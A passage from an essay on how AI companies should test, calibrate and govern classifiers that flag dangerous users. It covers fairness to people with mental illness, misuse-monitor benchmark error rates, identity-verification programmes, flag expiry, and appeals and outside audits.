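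This test detects reactions to an open disclosure but not to writing style. *DAIQ* (2025) comes closer to testing for the latter with an audit that gives a language model a question with no explicit demographic information and checks whether the model guesses the writer's demographics or declines. A company could run a similar audit for mental illness on the model behind its classifier, although a model that guesses when asked may not use the guess when it scores a user.

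The more thorough tests require people whose diagnoses the company knows, but the company is trying not to collect that information. Volunteers who agree to share their chats and complete a clinical interview would be the best source, though they may differ from other users. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) studies how to use the text of people's profiles to reduce a model's reliance on personal attributes that nobody has recorded. It warns that others could misuse such methods to infer private attributes, so a company should keep its testing tools away from the staff who assess users.

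### Does a trait earn its place?

Anyone who proposes adding a trait should have to show that it improves the classifier's decisions. Engineers can test this by building two versions of the classifier from the same past cases, one with the trait and one without. They should then freeze both and compare them on later cases, since the original cases would hide any overfitting.

A comparison of the classifier with and without a psychological trait should use the threshold at which the company acts. A trait might improve the ranking of low-risk users, and so raise the area under the curve, without changing who gets reviewed. The fairest test is to set both versions to flag the same number of accounts and count the real cases of misuse each one catches.

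With so few attackers, luck can easily decide the result. Suppose the version with the trait catches five attackers that the other misses, and misses two that the other catches. It looks better, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time. A company may need years of cases to detect a small benefit, and until it has them, the burden on users is a good reason to leave the trait out.

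Reviewers who decide which later cases were real must not know which users have the trait. If they are quicker to label an account dangerous when its owner is mentally ill, the trait will seem to predict danger when it only predicts their opinions. Independent facts, such as whether the police found a weapon, are better evidence than their judgments.

Testers also need to compare error rates between groups, because a low overall rate can hide a large difference. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless users with a diagnosis and 0.05% of those without one. If a quarter of harmless users have a diagnosis, the overall rate is only 0.1%, but that quarter receives 62.5% of the false alarms.

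### What recent monitoring benchmarks measured

Benchmarks for misuse detectors often report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Flynt (2026) shows in *OrgForge-IT* how much this number can leave out. He simulated 51 days of messages, logins and other records at a company where a few employees were threats, and had ten language models look for those employees. The models first picked out employees to investigate and then gave a verdict on each.

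DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts. Each flagged the two employees who counted as threats in the main test, plus one innocent man. But on records from before any employee had done anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%) and Llama flagged 39 (81.3%). These errors didn't affect the F1 scores, which covered only the final verdicts. At an AI company, each of those early flags could lead to a stranger reading someone's private conversations.

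The innocent man was the victim of a colleague who had tricked him over the phone and then got into his account. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight still treated the victim as a suspect. The simulation is small and artificial, with only two threats in the main comparison, so it can't show how often this would happen in a real company. But it does show that reviewers need to ask who was using an account before they judge its owner.

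*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) found a similar imbalance when scoring periods of activity for individual users. For the four users with the most data, the method caught 80% to 87% of the malicious periods, but only 29% to 47% of the periods it flagged were malicious. For one of these users, 29% of flagged periods were malicious, compared with 31% of all periods, so picking periods at random would have been about as accurate.

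Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, rejected the F1 score because it depends on how common misuse is in the test. They instead measured how many harmful cases a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Across about 6,200 artificial transcripts, they also tested what monitors do when a user makes a harmful request and the AI refuses. Most monitors that judged the AI's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of a set of these conversations.

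Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false alarms because the AI did nothing harmful. A team looking for dangerous users might disagree, since asking for help with a crime reveals something about the user even if the AI refuses. A company therefore has to decide whether it is measuring harm done by the AI or danger from the user before it can define an error. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

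Other benchmarks report both kinds of error. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scored 10,654 whole conversations, and *Iris Content Guard* (2026) scored requests and responses separately. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared 11 systems on single prompts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activity as it works. The last column of the table applies each pair of error rates to traffic in which one case in 1,000 is harmful.

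| Detector | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, ordinary coding sessions | 93.1% | 0.56% | 14% |
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 90.8% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4, tested by Mariaccia and colleagues | about 87% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| *Iris Content Guard*, responses | 93.2% | 5% | 1.8% |
| *Iris Content Guard*, requests | 78.6% | 5% | 1.5% |
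| NeMo, tested by Mariaccia and colleagues | 80% to 86% | 18.9% | under 0.5% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different material. The 5% for *Iris Content Guard* is a limit its developers chose. The first row is a rough estimate, since Alfano and colleagues measured the 93.1% on passages and the 0.56% on whole sessions. Their detector flagged 5.44% of a more challenging set of harmless sessions, almost ten times the earlier rate. A company therefore has to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

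*Iris Content Guard* caught more harmful responses than harmful requests, perhaps because a response shows what help the AI gave, while the purpose of a request is often unclear. None of these detectors needed a diagnosis or a personality score. But the benchmarks test whether a system recognises harmful content or activity, and none follows users to see who later hurts someone.

### Matching the response to the evidence

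A company can respond more strongly as its evidence improves. In the two-stage example, about one in 1,100 people flagged by the behavioural screen is an attacker. Under the earlier assumptions, that justifies more guarded answers but not a police visit. After human review, the figure rises to about one in 15, which justifies a visit.

OpenAI already uses mild responses to requests about hacking. Its systems can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and none of these requires the company to decide that the user is a criminal. A security engineer who is flagged by mistake loses some time, and can contact support if the system has blocked clearly defensive work.

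Flags should also expire. Suppose a screen wrongly flags a new random 0.1% of harmless users each month. If flags never expired, about 3.5 million of 100 million users would carry one after three years. If each flag lasted three months, about 300,000 would. In practice, false alarms probably fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer people would be flagged, but the burden on each would be worse.

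The argument against letting records expire is that attackers may prepare for months or years. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the first account. A company could let a weak warning sign or a note about suicidal feelings expire within weeks, but keep a threat that a reviewer has confirmed on file much longer. When an old record comes up again, the reviewer should see what the user wrote and when, not just a label.

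### Checking identity instead of guessing intent

Some requests are routine from professionals but dangerous from other people. For example, a security tester and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same software flaw. A company can restrict the capability to people who prove who they are, instead of guessing which kind of user is asking.

OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak. Ordinary users keep the standard safeguards, while approved users get fewer refusals for security work. Individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security, a physical security key and an identity check. To get fewer refusals on some models, including Astra, users need the more permissive tier, Daybreak Red. OpenAI also considers how an applicant plans to use the models, and permits work only on systems the applicant owns or has permission to test.

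The identity check includes a government document and the kind of customer screening that banks do, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't meet the security requirements go back to standard access and can still use ChatGPT.

Anthropic has also begun to require identity checks for certain capabilities. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, users show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations.

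Unlike a risk score, these checks rely on facts that applicants can document. Applicants who are refused still get the same service as most other people.

But knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend. The Florida analyst who described killing his former girlfriend had a real name, a good job and no criminal record. Identity checks also don't help against plans that need no special capability, such as an attack with a gun the user already owns. They suit hacking and biology, where a small group of professionals needs help that most people don't need.

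They also exclude some legitimate users. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and some researchers have no acceptable documents. The checks can also go wrong. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

### Appeals and outside audits

An appeal is useful only if the user can respond to the reason for the decision. A novelist accused of planning a murder can show the manuscript, but someone flagged for an inferred personality disorder could respond only by giving the AI company their medical records.

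People who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can appeal through a form that goes to its safeguards team. In Daybreak, OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. That is tolerable when the applicant keeps ordinary access, but it would be a poor model for bans. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal, preferably before seeing the risk score, so that the score doesn't sway the second decision too.

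Successful appeals reveal some of a classifier's mistakes, but only those affecting people who knew about the decision and had the energy to contest it. Someone having a psychotic episode may be among the least likely to appeal. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that the system is fair to people with mental illness.

Outsiders currently can't check most of this. Mariaccia and colleagues could test products that anyone can buy or download, but had no access to the monitors that large AI companies run on their own users. The researchers call for independent audits, for which California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers a partial precedent. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims.

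In addition to reviewing the written policy, an auditor of a user-risk classifier would need to add a mental-health disclosure to test accounts and see whether their scores rise, compare false-alarm rates between groups on recent cases, and examine a random sample of both the cases that reviewers dismissed and those they referred. Companies would reasonably object to publishing their detection methods, so the auditor could publish the error rates and keep the methods secret.
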